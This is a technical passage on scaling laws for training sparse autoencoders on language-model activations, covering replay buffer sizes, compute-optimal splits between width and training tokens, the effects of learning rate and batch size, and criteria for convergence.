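The study has only one run per setting, so it has no direct measure of random variation. That variation is probably small, since two SAEs that chanind-goodfire trained with identical settings on another model differed in EV by only 0.0001.

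Very small buffers lowered EV substantially. With 128 million training tokens and 32,000 latents, EV was 0.587 with 1 million unique activations and 0.661 with no replay. With 64,000 latents and 1 million unique activations, EV was 0.586, so the additional latents did not help at that level of variety. As the buffers grew, EV rose quickly and then levelled off.

Koriagin and colleagues count a buffer as large enough if its EV is within 0.005 of the best on its curve. The table gives the smallest such buffer, with the number of passes through it in brackets.

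| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16) | 20 million (32) | 20 million (64) |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8) | 40 million (16) | 40 million (32) |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8) | 80 million (8) | 80 million (16) |
| 128,000 | 16 million (8) | 80 million (8) | 160 million (8) |

They report each result as a saturation interval that runs up to the next buffer size tested, such as 20 to 40 million for the narrowest SAE at the two larger budgets. Replay reduces storage by a factor equal to the number of passes, which ranges from 8 to 64. For the narrowest SAE at the largest budget, storage falls from 9.54 TiB to 153 GiB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

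In the right-hand column, the buffer size doubles each time the width doubles, at about 1,250 unique activations per latent. The three narrower SAEs needed the same buffer size at 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens. The widest SAE needed twice as many unique activations at the larger budget, and its EV was still rising with more training. A short run can make a small buffer look sufficient because the SAE has not trained long enough to benefit from a bigger one.

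The doubling is only approximate. Each buffer was twice the size of the one before, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between the smallest buffer that passed and the one half its size. Between 16,000 and 128,000 latents, the requirement could therefore have grown by a factor of 4 to 16, which means an exponent between 0.67 and 1.33. The argument from rare features in the previous section gave an exponent of 1 + *a*, which fits this range if *a* is 0.26 but not if it is 0.5. This is a weak test, though, because rare features have so little effect on EV.

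### The value of a repeated activation

To put a number on replay, Koriagin and colleagues borrowed a formula from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a study of training language models on repeated text. Let *R* = *T*/*U* − 1 be the number of passes after the first. Suppose that the value of each further pass decays exponentially, so that after *r* repeats another pass is worth $e^{-r/R^*}$ of a fresh one. Adding up the value of all the repeats gives

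$$T_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + \int_0^R e^{-r/R^*}\,dr\right] = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

This is the effective activation count, the number of fresh activations that would train the SAE as well as the replayed buffer does. The constant *R*\* measures how much replay the SAE can use before the benefit fades. If *R* is far below *R*\*, repeats are nearly as good as fresh activations and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is close to *T*. If *R* is far above it, further passes add almost nothing, and $T_{\text{eff}}$ levels off near *U*(1 + *R*\*).

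Koriagin and colleagues estimated *R*\* by fitting a joint law for EV to all 96 runs. The fit was clearly better when *R*\* could vary with width, and it gave $R^* \propto n^{-0.526}$, so doubling the width multiplies *R*\* by 0.69. With width measured in thousands, the unit in which the published constants match the data, *R*\* is about 24 for 16,000 latents, 17 for 32,000, 12 for 64,000 and 8 for 128,000. The effect over a run of 1.28 billion training tokens is large:

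| Width | Unique activations | Passes | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 465 million |
| 128,000 | 20 million | 64 | 181 million |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 908 million |

The likely reason is that a wider SAE's additional latents go to rarer features, and replay can't supply examples that a small buffer lacks.

The formula is useful for choosing a buffer, but not exact. It agreed with the measured saturation interval in six of the 12 combinations of width and budget, and recommended a buffer one size larger in the other six. That is the safer error, though Koriagin and colleagues warn that it may not hold elsewhere. The fit was worst for the shortest runs. For the widest SAE at 128 million tokens, the typical error was 0.008, above the 0.005 tolerance used to choose the buffer.

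Language models show a similar pattern, but they tolerate less repetition. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. With the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

Chai and Xiong also found two problems that could affect SAEs. First, $T_{\text{eff}}$ can never be smaller than *U*, so the formula rules out cases where replay makes a model worse than a single pass would. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text did end up worse. Second, repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next gave clearly higher loss than spreading the same number of repeats across training. If SAEs behave the same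 way, researchers should go through the whole buffer on each pass.

### How far the result carries over

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the test in several other settings, mostly with 32,000 latents. EV levelled off in the same way at layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1 8B and in three sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. At 640 million training tokens, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all needed 40 million unique activations. Training on Python code also required 40 million, but training on mathematical text required 80 million. A buffer size chosen on web text may therefore be too small for other data. None of these checks varied the width, so the evidence that the buffer should grow with width comes from one layer of one model.

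The recommended buffer also depends on how much EV a researcher is willing to lose. These are the smallest buffers that passed under three tolerances, all at 640 million training tokens:

| Width | Within 0.0025 | Within 0.005 | Within 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 40 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| 32,000 | 80 million | 40 million | 20 million |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 80 million | 40 million |
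| 128,000 | 160 million | 80 million | 40 million |

For the widest SAE, the storage saving falls to 4 times at the strictest tolerance and rises to 16 times at the loosest. Doubling the width raised EV by only 0.02 to 0.03 at the largest budget, so a tolerance of 0.005 gives up a noticeable part of that gain.

Other measures of quality level off at different points. The team ran 24 of the SAEs trained on 640 million tokens through SAEBench, a standard set of tests. For each test, they looked for the smallest buffer whose score fell short of the best by no more than 5% of the range of scores on that curve.

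| Measure | 16,000 latents | 32,000 latents | 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (within 0.005) | 20 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Reconstruction error | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Automated interpretability | 40 million | 160 million | 160 million |
| Feature absorption | 80 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Sparse probing | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |

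Reconstruction error and EV measure the same thing on different scales, so the gap between the first two rows comes entirely from their different definitions of "close enough". Automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and uses the description to predict when the latent activates, kept improving slightly with larger buffers. Sparse probing, which tests whether a known concept can be detected from a few latents, barely changed. Feature absorption got somewhat worse with larger buffers for the two wider SAEs. None of the measures dropped sharply at the buffer size chosen using EV, which reasonably supports choosing it that way.

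These tests do not check whether replay produces the same latents as fresh data, and it might not. The study by Ghosh and colleagues, in which matches with a reference SAE kept rising after reconstruction had nearly settled, also included an SAE with an L1 penalty, whose share of matching latents rose from 28% at 5 million activations to 47% at 50 million. They used each activation only once, so their results can't show whether replaying the first 5 million would have raised the share as much. Anyone who plans to study individual latents should be cautious about using the smallest buffer that EV allows.

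Ghosh and colleagues also compared keeping a random sample of activations with keeping activations that were far apart from each other. The far-apart activations gave better automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. A buffer meant to stand in for fresh data should therefore be a random sample.

### What replay does to the cost

With replay, the researcher produces only *U* activations but still trains the SAE on *T* tokens, so the cost becomes

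$$C = Ug + Tsn$$

The compute saving is smaller than the storage saving, because replay does nothing to reduce the cost of training the SAE. For Llama-3.1 8B at layer 15 and 1.28 billion training tokens, the buffers in the earlier table give these savings over fresh activations:

| Width | Storage saving | Compute saving, dense | Compute saving, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 64 times | 8.5 times | 29 times |
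| 32,000 | 32 times | 4.7 times | 15 times |
| 64,000 | 16 times | 2.8 times | 7.7 times |
| 128,000 | 8 times | 1.8 times | 4.1 times |

These figures count operations only. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time, and slow disks could reduce the benefit.

If an SAE needs a fixed number *u* of unique activations per latent, then *U* = *un* and the cost simplifies to

$$C = n\,(ug + sT)$$

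At 1,250 activations per latent, producing the activations and training a dense SAE take equal compute when *T* is about 180 million tokens, whatever the width. With sparse kernels, they take equal compute at about 1.1 billion tokens. In much longer runs, training the SAE accounts for most of the compute, and the total is again roughly proportional to *nT*. A group that can store and replay its activations therefore needs much less compute for each additional training token than one that produces them fresh, but doubling the width doubles the compute for its whole run.

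## Sweeping width and training steps to find the compute-optimal frontier

The formulas give the compute for any combination of width and training tokens, but researchers have to find the loss by experiment. They train many small SAEs with different widths and numbers of steps. The lowest loss at each level of compute, together with the width and token count that reach it, is a point on the compute-optimal frontier. Researchers then extrapolate the frontier to the budget of the run they want to do.

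### The procedure

The researcher fixes the subject model, layer, loss function and sparsity setting (*k* or λ) and trains a grid of runs, for example with six widths and six step counts, each double the one before. If compute is proportional to width times steps, doubling the width and halving the steps leaves compute unchanged, so the grid contains groups of runs that use equal compute.

The table shows one such group of five runs, which all use the same SAE compute. The EV comes from a formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to their 96 runs on Llama-3.1 8B, assuming no replay.

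| Width | Training tokens | Predicted EV |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1,024 million | 0.659 |
| 32,000 | 512 million | 0.677 |
| 64,000 | 256 million | 0.685 |
| 128,000 | 128 million | 0.685 |
| 256,000 | 64 million | 0.677 |

The dictionary is too narrow at the top of the table and trains too briefly at the bottom. A smooth curve through the five points peaks at about 92,000 latents, with an EV of 0.686. The peak is so flat that every width from 64,000 to 128,000 has an EV within about 0.001 of the maximum, so a small error in EV can shift the apparent best width by 40%. If the best run in a group is the narrowest or the widest, the true optimum may lie outside the grid, and the researcher needs to add more widths.

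Repeating this at each compute level gives a series of best widths, *n*\*, and best token counts, *T*\*. The researcher then fits a power law to each:

$$n^* \propto C^{\,p}, \qquad T^* \propto C^{\,q}$$

If compute is proportional to *nT*, then *p* and *q* must add up to 1. With *p* = 0.5, a budget 100 times larger calls for 10 times as many latents and tokens. With *p* = 0.6, it calls for 16 times as many latents and 6.3 times as many tokens.

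The method comes from language-model training, where compute can go toward a bigger model or more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) introduced it, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) revised it. Their exponents for how optimal model size grows with compute were very different, 0.88 and 0.5 respectively, for reasons that also apply to SAEs.

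### Anthropic's sweeps

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) described a sweep over SAEs trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The loss was the mean squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. The team found similar patterns with other weightings, and with the number of active latents in place of the L1 penalty. Losses with different weightings are not comparable, so the team chose the weighting by looking at which latents were most useful for interpretability.

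In May, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, again with an L1 weight of 5. Over the range they tested, the lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best width and number of steps both rose approximately as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They used the analysis to choose the number of training steps for their largest SAE, which had 33,554,432 latents. About 65% of these were dead by the end of training.

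The text of the paper gives no exponents, and the team left the units off some plots because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. Compute in their setting is proportional to width times steps, so the exponents must add up to about 1, and the statement about growth implies that the one for width is above 0.5. Another group can't take its settings from this and has to run its own sweep, as Anthropic suggested in April.

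Templeton and colleagues warned that the faster growth of width might not continue at larger budgets. They treated the loss as a useful proxy for dictionary quality but had "little confidence that it is optimal". The April note adds that the details probably depend on the subject model, the layer and the optimiser, and that tuning the learning rate along with width and steps might change the trends. It also recommends looking at the latents themselves, because the link between loss and usefulness may not hold at large scale.

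Another part of the April update shows how this link can fail. In some cases the team saw, halving the width and training for twice as long, which takes the same compute, changed the mean squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active latents per token by 30%. Fixing λ therefore does not hold sparsity constant. A TopK sweep avoids this problem because k directly sets the number of active latents.

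### OpenAI's fit and a test on text embeddings

Gao and colleagues followed Anthropic's approach with TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations. Their fit for the lowest normalised MSE at each budget was

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where *C* is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. At a billionth of that compute, the formula gives a normalised MSE of 0.41, and at a hundred-thousandth it gives 0.24. Halving the part of the loss above the floor of 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute. The smallest SAEs did not follow the trend.

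The formula predicts the loss at a given budget, but not the width or number of tokens needed to reach it. The team also doubted that the lowest loss is the right target for an SAE, and ran a separate series of SAEs to convergence.

Later in 2024, in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in text embeddings, each of which is a single vector that summarises a whole document. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and, separately, 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. The loss fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of −0.11 at *k* = 16 and −0.16 at *k* = 64.

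This supports the general pattern, but only over a narrow range of widths, from about 3,000 to 14,000 latents, or two to nine times the embedding dimension. O'Neill and colleagues also counted compute at each step within a run, so most of their points come from SAEs that were still training. Their exponents are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because they fitted a power law with no floor.

### A formula for the best split

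A researcher can also fit one formula to every run in the grid and calculate the optimum from it. The usual choice, which Hoffmann and colleagues used for language models, adds a loss due to limited width to a loss due to limited training:

$$L(n, T) = E + A\,n^{-a} + B\,T^{-b}$$

*E* is the irreducible loss, and *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants. Suppose first that only SAE training counts, so that $C = snT$, where *s* is the training cost per latent per token. Then $T = C/(sn)$, and the loss at a fixed budget depends only on width:

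$$L(n) = E + A\,n^{-a} + B\left(\frac{sn}{C}\right)^{b}$$

The second term falls as the dictionary gets wider, and the third rises because there are fewer tokens. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$a\,A\,n^{-a} = b\,B\,T^{-b}$$

At the best split, *a* times the loss from limited width equals *b* times the loss from limited training. Solving for width and tokens gives

$$n^* = \left(\frac{aA}{bB}\right)^{\frac{1}{a+b}}\left(\frac{C}{s}\right)^{\frac{b}{a+b}}, \qquad T^* = \left(\frac{aA}{bB}\right)^{-\frac{1}{a+b}}\left(\frac{C}{s}\right)^{\frac{a}{a+b}}$$

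Along the frontier, the loss minus *E* falls as $C^{-ab/(a+b)}$. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the loss falls more slowly with width than with tokens, so width has to grow faster than tokens to keep the two loss terms in balance. Anthropic's result therefore corresponds to *a* < *b*.

Koriagin and colleagues fitted this form to EV, with the signs reversed because higher is better. Without replay, their law is

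$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,n^{-0.486} - 0.440\,T^{-0.477}$$

with *n* in thousands of latents and *T* in millions of tokens. The two exponents are almost equal, so the optimal width grows as $C^{0.495}$ and the optimal number of tokens as $C^{0.505}$. The best ratio stays close to 2,000 tokens per latent over a wide range of budgets.

If every feature needs the same number of examples, as the rare-feature argument assumes, tokens should grow clearly faster than width. In this formula, that would mean $b = a/(1+a)$, or 0.33 here. The fitted value of 0.477 is much higher, so EV improves faster with training than the argument implies, probably because rare features have so little effect on EV.

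The formula has a weakness that matters for the optimum. Because it simply adds the two losses, a wider dictionary brings the same gain however long the SAE trains. The measured gains from 16,000 to 128,000 latents were not constant:

| Training tokens | Measured gain in EV | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| 640 million | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.067 | 0.054 |

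The gain from width was about twice as large in the longest runs as in the shortest. The formula predicts an EV of 0.685 for 128,000 latents and 128 million tokens, but the best measured value was 0.673. The optimal width at that budget is therefore probably less than 92,000 latents. A formula with a term for the interaction between width and tokens might fit better, but estimating that term would require more short runs of wide SAEs.

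### Counting the cost of fresh activations

If the researcher has to produce a fresh activation for every training token, the budget is $C = T(g + sn)$, where *g* is the compute to produce one activation. Substituting $T = C/(g + sn)$ and setting the derivative to zero as before gives

$$a\,A\,n^{-a} = b\,B\,T^{-b}\cdot\frac{sn}{g + sn}$$

The last factor is the share of compute used to train the SAE. When the dictionary is narrow, this share is small, and the optimum moves towards more latents (as long as *b* is below 1, as it is here) and fewer tokens. When the dictionary is very wide, the share is close to 1, and the earlier result holds again.

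The next table applies this to layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with dense training and the formula for EV above. Budgets are in FLOPs.

| Budget | Best split if activations are free | Best split with fresh activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 102,000 latents, 199 million tokens | 148,000 latents, 70 million tokens |
| 10¹⁹ | 320,000 latents, 636 million tokens | 381,000 latents, 389 million tokens |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 million latents, 2.0 billion tokens | 1.07 million latents, 1.7 billion tokens |

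At the smallest budget, counting the activations raises the best width by 44% and cuts the tokens by about two-thirds, but at the largest budget the width hardly changes. The table shows only the direction and rough size of the effect, not recommended settings, because most of these widths are far beyond the 128,000 latents that Koriagin and colleagues tested and the formula overestimates how well wide SAEs perform in short runs.

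Including the compute used to produce activations also changes the exponents. Between the first and last rows, the best width grows approximately as $C^{0.43}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.69}$, compared with exponents of 0.495 and 0.505 when that compute is ignored. The relationship is no longer an exact power law, because the width exponent changes with the budget. It would be $b/(1+a)$, or 0.32, for very small budgets, where almost all the compute goes to producing activations, and it rises towards 0.495 as the budget grows. A power law fitted to small runs would therefore underestimate the best width for a large one.

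Replay can push the optimum the other way. With a buffer of *u* unique activations per latent, the budget is $C = n(ug + sT)$, and the condition becomes

$$a\,A\,n^{-a}\cdot\frac{sT}{ug + sT} = b\,B\,T^{-b}$$

which favours fewer latents and more tokens than a calculation based on SAE training alone. This assumes that repeated activations are worth nearly as much as fresh ones. Two groups with the same total compute can therefore have different best widths because one stores its activations and the other doesn't.

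### What the irreducible loss does to the exponents

The irreducible loss *E* drops out of the derivative, so it doesn't directly affect the best split. Researchers who read the best widths straight off the grid can ignore it, but those who fit a formula to the losses need to include it, because omitting it makes the loss seem to fall more slowly than it does.

A straight line on logarithmic axes, drawn through OpenAI's curve at 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ of GPT-4's pretraining compute, has a slope of −0.059, although the exponent in the curve's formula is −0.084. At a budget equal to GPT-4's pretraining compute, the line predicts a normalised MSE of 0.12, compared with 0.146 from the formula.

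Zaher and colleagues faced this problem in their study of Gemma Scope. Only two widths were available at every layer, and two points aren't enough to distinguish a steep curve with a floor from a shallow one without. Only six layers in each model had the three or more widths needed to estimate a floor, so Zaher and colleagues fitted most layers without one. They caution that the resulting exponents underestimate the true ones wherever a floor exists.

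Even with many runs, the floor is hard to estimate. Gao and colleagues also fitted a law to fully trained SAEs on GPT-4, and its floor is 0.20 at *k* = 32 and 0.16 at *k* = 512, compared with 0.09 in their compute law. With unlimited compute the two laws should reach the same loss, so at least one of these estimates is far from the true value. This uncertainty also affects the exponent, because a fit with a higher floor will have a steeper exponent.

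Training length sets a second floor on the loss, which longer training lowers. In a sweep that varies only the width, the loss levels off at $E + B\,T^{-b}$. In Koriagin and colleagues' formula, $B\,T^{-b}$ is 0.043 for SAEs trained on 128 million tokens, about as much as limited width adds to the loss at 64,000 latents. A researcher who mistook this floor for a property of the activations would conclude too early that wider dictionaries don't help.

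A fit that ignores the floor usually underestimates both *a* and *b*. The split depends on $b/(a+b)$, so it can remain roughly correct if both shrink by the same proportion, but the predicted loss will still be wrong.

### Learning rate, batch size and schedule

The results of a sweep depend on the training procedure as well as on the sizes tested. A setting that hurts every run equally leaves the fitted exponents unchanged, but one that hurts small runs more than large ones, or wide SAEs more than narrow ones, changes them.

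The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is the clearest example. Templeton and colleagues held it fixed throughout their sweep, then tuned it at several points along the frontier and found that the best value fell approximately as a power law in compute. They extrapolated this trend to their larger runs and tried a narrow range of values around the predicted value.

The fixed learning rate was therefore wrong for at least part of the sweep. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which SAEs converge is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a dictionary 64 times wider needs a rate 8 times lower. A fixed rate that suits narrow SAEs would train wide ones poorly and make width look less valuable than it is. A rate low enough for wide SAEs would make narrow ones learn slowly, so small budgets would seem to need extra steps. The best number of steps would then appear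 to grow more slowly with compute than it does, and the best width more quickly. Either error could have affected Anthropic's exponents.

Batch size matters for a similar reason. One billion tokens gives about 244,000 updates at a batch size of 4,096 but only about 7,600 at 131,072. Gao and colleagues found that batch size strongly affected the lowest loss at a given budget, but barely affected the loss of fully trained SAEs as long as the other settings suited it. They found the same for gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. These settings mostly change how fast an SAE learns, which is what a compute-limited sweep measures. The best learning rate was about four times higher for reaching the lowest loss at a fixed budget than for training to convergence.

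Settings vary widely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a revised recipe that still uses scaling laws to set the learning rate and number of steps but changes most of the defaults.

| | Anthropic, April 2024 | Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 2,048 or 4,096 | 131,072 in most runs | 32,768 |
| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | tuned on small runs | 0.0002 |
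| Learning-rate schedule | falls to zero over the last 20% | constant | falls to zero over the last 20% |
| Sparsity setting | penalty rises over the first 5% | *k* fixed | penalty rises over the whole run |

An exponent from one column may not apply to a run that uses the settings in another.

The learning rate schedule also determines how many runs a sweep needs. With a constant learning rate, a checkpoint saved after 50,000 steps is the same as a run that stopped there, so one long run per width supplies the results for every step count. If the learning rate falls towards the end of training, a run planned for 50,000 steps has already had its period of low learning rate, which usually lowers the loss, but the 50,000-step checkpoint from a run planned for 200,000 steps has not. Using that checkpoint in place of the shorter run therefore usually makes 50,000 steps of training look worse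 than it is.

The 2025 recipe makes checkpoints even less suitable. Halfway through a run, the sparsity penalty has only half its final weight, so the checkpoint has been trained with a different loss function and probably has more active latents. Each combination of width and steps therefore needs its own complete run. If each step count is double the previous one, these runs use about twice as much compute as one long run per width.

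### Why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents disagreed

The disagreement over language models shows how much these details can matter. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.88, the optimal model for a compute budget 1,000 times larger is 437 times bigger and trains on 2.3 times as much text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.5, model size and text both grow by a factor of 32. The first result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues used the second to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

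Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the difference using more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They began by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' setup and then corrected one thing at a time. These are the exponents for model size on RefinedWeb, one of their two datasets:

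| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.84 |
| Compute for the last layer included | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The first correction was to count the compute used by the model's last layer. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out, so they underestimated compute by roughly 90% for the smallest models and 10% for the largest. An SAE sweep that leaves out the compute for generating fresh activations has almost the same problem. On layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B with dense training, generating activations takes 90% of the compute at 16,384 latents and 12% at 1,048,576. Leaving it out also biases the result in the same direction, raising the width exponent from 0.43 to 0.495 in the example above.

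The second problem was the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. This was longer than the entire optimal run for small models, so they had to train for too long to complete it. The estimated optimal number of tokens was therefore too high at small budgets and grew too slowly as budgets increased, which made the optimal model size appear to grow too fast. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warm-up tokens equal to the model's parameter count. Anthropic's 2024 recipe avoids a similar problem by increasing the sparsity penalty over a fixed percentage of the run rather than a fixed number of steps.

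Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning-rate decay was responsible. Matching it to the length of each run lowered the loss substantially but moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. It also nearly doubled the compute for the experiment, from 1.54 × 10²⁰ to 2.99 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. For language models, at least, a sweep with a constant learning rate can give the right exponent even though it overstates the loss. This may not hold for SAE recipes that also change the sparsity penalty during training.

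The last correction tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of Adam's averaging constants for each model size. The original batch of about 524,000 tokens was so large that the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Tuning lowered the exponent by about 0.1 compared with the third row, which also has no matched decay.

An error of that size would be enough to explain Anthropic's finding. Templeton and colleagues reported only that width grew "somewhat more quickly" than steps, and they used one learning rate for the whole sweep. If the true exponents were both 0.5, a bias of 0.1 would make them look like 0.6 for width and 0.4 for steps. Their result is good evidence that width and steps should both grow as power laws, but weak evidence that width should grow faster. Koriagin and colleagues found nearly equal exponents, but this doesn't settle whether width should grow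 faster, because they also used one peak learning rate for every width unless otherwise stated, and their formula fits short runs of wide SAEs poorly.

An error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the recommended width by a factor of two over a thousandfold increase in compute. This would have little effect on the loss because the peak is so flat. In the first table's example, halving the width from its best value and doubling the tokens lowers the predicted EV by only 0.004, but quadruples the number of tokens per latent.

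The most direct check on a sweep is to predict the loss of a run that was not part of the fit. Porian and colleagues trained their largest model with the size and settings that their fits recommended for a larger budget, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. The loss followed a smooth, predictable trend only after they tuned the optimiser, so an irregular frontier may be a sign of badly chosen settings.

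Koriagin and colleagues made two such tests with SAEs. A fit to the runs of 128 million and 1.28 billion tokens predicted EV at 640 million tokens with a typical error of 0.003. A fit to the three narrower widths predicted the EV of the 128,000-latent SAE well at 1.28 billion tokens but less accurately in shorter runs. Their formula puts the best training length for that width at about 250 million tokens when only SAE compute is counted, and lower still when the compute for generating fresh activations is included. The predictions were therefore least reliable near the frontier, so a sweep meant to find it should include more short runs of the widest SAEs.

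## Deciding when a dictionary has converged

A sweep finds the split with the lowest loss, but Gao and colleagues call this target "arguably unprincipled" for an SAE. A language model's loss measures the predictions people use it for, but people use an SAE for its latents. They also argue that comparing error across widths is unfair because a wider dictionary has a looser bottleneck.

With *k* = 32, an SAE describes each activation by picking 32 latents and giving each a strength. There are about $2^{330}$ ways to pick them from a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and about $2^{426}$ from one of 131,072. The wider dictionary can therefore describe an activation more precisely with the same number of active latents, whether or not the extra latents match anything in the model. In the limit, an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 would have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each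 one perfectly, but its dictionary would have no structure worth studying.

Extra latents that capture real features also lower the error, so the gain from width isn't entirely an artefact. The loss alone doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

The alternative is to train each width to convergence, until its loss is within a small tolerance of its plateau. This gives the best reconstruction the training method can reach at that width, but it ignores compute and gives no way to choose the width. Gao and colleagues say they would ideally train for some number of tokens between the two criteria, though they give no rule for where to stop. They stopped training their own 16-million-latent SAE before it converged. The compute frontier is therefore still useful for dividing a fixed budget between width and tokens, and the convergence criterion is a check on how far the resulting dictionary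 is from convergence.

### How many tokens convergence takes

In OpenAI's runs, the number of tokens to convergence grew approximately as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. With the GPT-2 exponent, wider dictionaries need the following increases:

| Width | Training tokens | Tokens per latent | SAE training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 times | 40% | 40 times |
| 100 times | 16 times | 16% | 1,600 times |
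| 1,000 times | 63 times | 6% | 63,000 times |

The compute needed to train a dictionary of width $n$ to convergence grows as $n^{1.6}$, so the widest dictionary that a compute budget $C$ can train to convergence grows as about $C^{0.62}$. For GPT-4, the second exponent is 0.61.

Training a wider SAE to convergence takes much more compute for a modest gain in reconstruction. At *k* = 32, the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to the converged loss of their GPT-4 SAEs gives a normalised MSE of 0.51 for 16,384 latents and 0.42 for 131,072. Reaching the lower error takes about 31 times as much compute.

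Gao and colleagues warn that the individual fits behind these exponents are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tested only a few learning rates and the number of tokens needed depends on the learning rate. Lower learning rates require more tokens, and wide SAEs need lower learning rates, so this may explain some of the growth in tokens with width.

In one set of runs by Gao and colleagues, with 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the learning rate changed how steeply the tokens needed for convergence rose with width. At the lowest rate they tried, the narrowest SAE converged after 1.3 billion tokens and the widest after 7.9 billion, so the tokens needed grew as width to the power of about 0.5. At the highest rate, the narrowest took 1.2 billion and the widest 2.0 billion, an exponent of only about 0.15. An SAE trained at a high rate may converge sooner but to a worse loss, so the smaller exponent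 isn't necessarily the better estimate.

The same figures suggest that the 16-million-latent SAE stopped short of convergence. It was 256 times wider than the widest SAE in that set, so the fitted exponents imply that it needed roughly 28 to 37 times as many tokens to converge, or between about 55 billion and 290 billion, but it trained on only 40 billion. Convergence times may differ between models, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

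The trend can't continue indefinitely. With an exponent of 0.6, tokens per latent fall as $n^{-0.4}$, so at some width the average latent would have almost no examples to learn from. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide TopK SAE with their starting weights would be optimal before any training, so the exponent could stay very slightly below 1, but they don't expect this to matter at realistic widths.

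The average latent is far from the limit, because width must grow about 300 times before tokens per latent fall tenfold. The rarest latents should run short of tokens much sooner. The argument from feature frequencies gave an exponent above 1. The measured exponent is lower, probably because rare latents hardly affect the loss used to define convergence.

### Waiting for the loss to settle

A researcher who wants to stop training when the loss is close to its plateau has to estimate that plateau before the run reaches it. In the formula that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to explained variance, the shortfall due to limited training is $0.440\,T^{-0.477}$, with *T* in millions of tokens. It drops to 0.02 at about 650 million tokens, 0.01 at 2.8 billion and 0.005 at 12 billion. Halving the shortfall takes 4.3 times as many tokens, so a claim that an SAE has converged means little without the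 size of shortfall that counts as converged.

A curve that looks flat may also still be rising. With the same exponent, if the last doubling of tokens raised EV by 0.004, further training could raise it by up to about 0.010 more.

These figures are only illustrations, since the formula is based on runs of at most 1.28 billion tokens. The formula also gives the same number of tokens for every width, which conflicts with OpenAI's finding that wider SAEs take longer to converge. This is further evidence that the formula needs a term for the interaction between width and tokens.

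The loss at which an SAE plateaus also depends on the learning rate. An SAE trained at the rate that works best for the compute frontier can level off at a higher loss than it would reach at a lower rate. Gao and colleagues tried several schedules that lower the rate during training, but none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed to converge.

The more serious problem is that SAEs with a good loss can miss nearly all of the true directions, as seen earlier on artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports SAEs that explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

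### Counting tokens or dead latents

No single number of tokens per latent suits every SAE width, although a fixed number is the easiest rule to plan around because it needs no monitoring. In OpenAI's set of runs, the narrowest SAE converged after 440,000 to 630,000 tokens per latent, and the widest after only 30,000 to 120,000. A ratio taken from a narrow SAE would therefore keep a wide one training long after its loss had settled. For learning rare features, however, the same ratio would be too low, since their frequencies imply that tokens per latent should rise with width. A fixed number also ignores sparsity, even though an SAE with *k* = 64 gives its latents twice as many learning events per token as one with *k* = 32.

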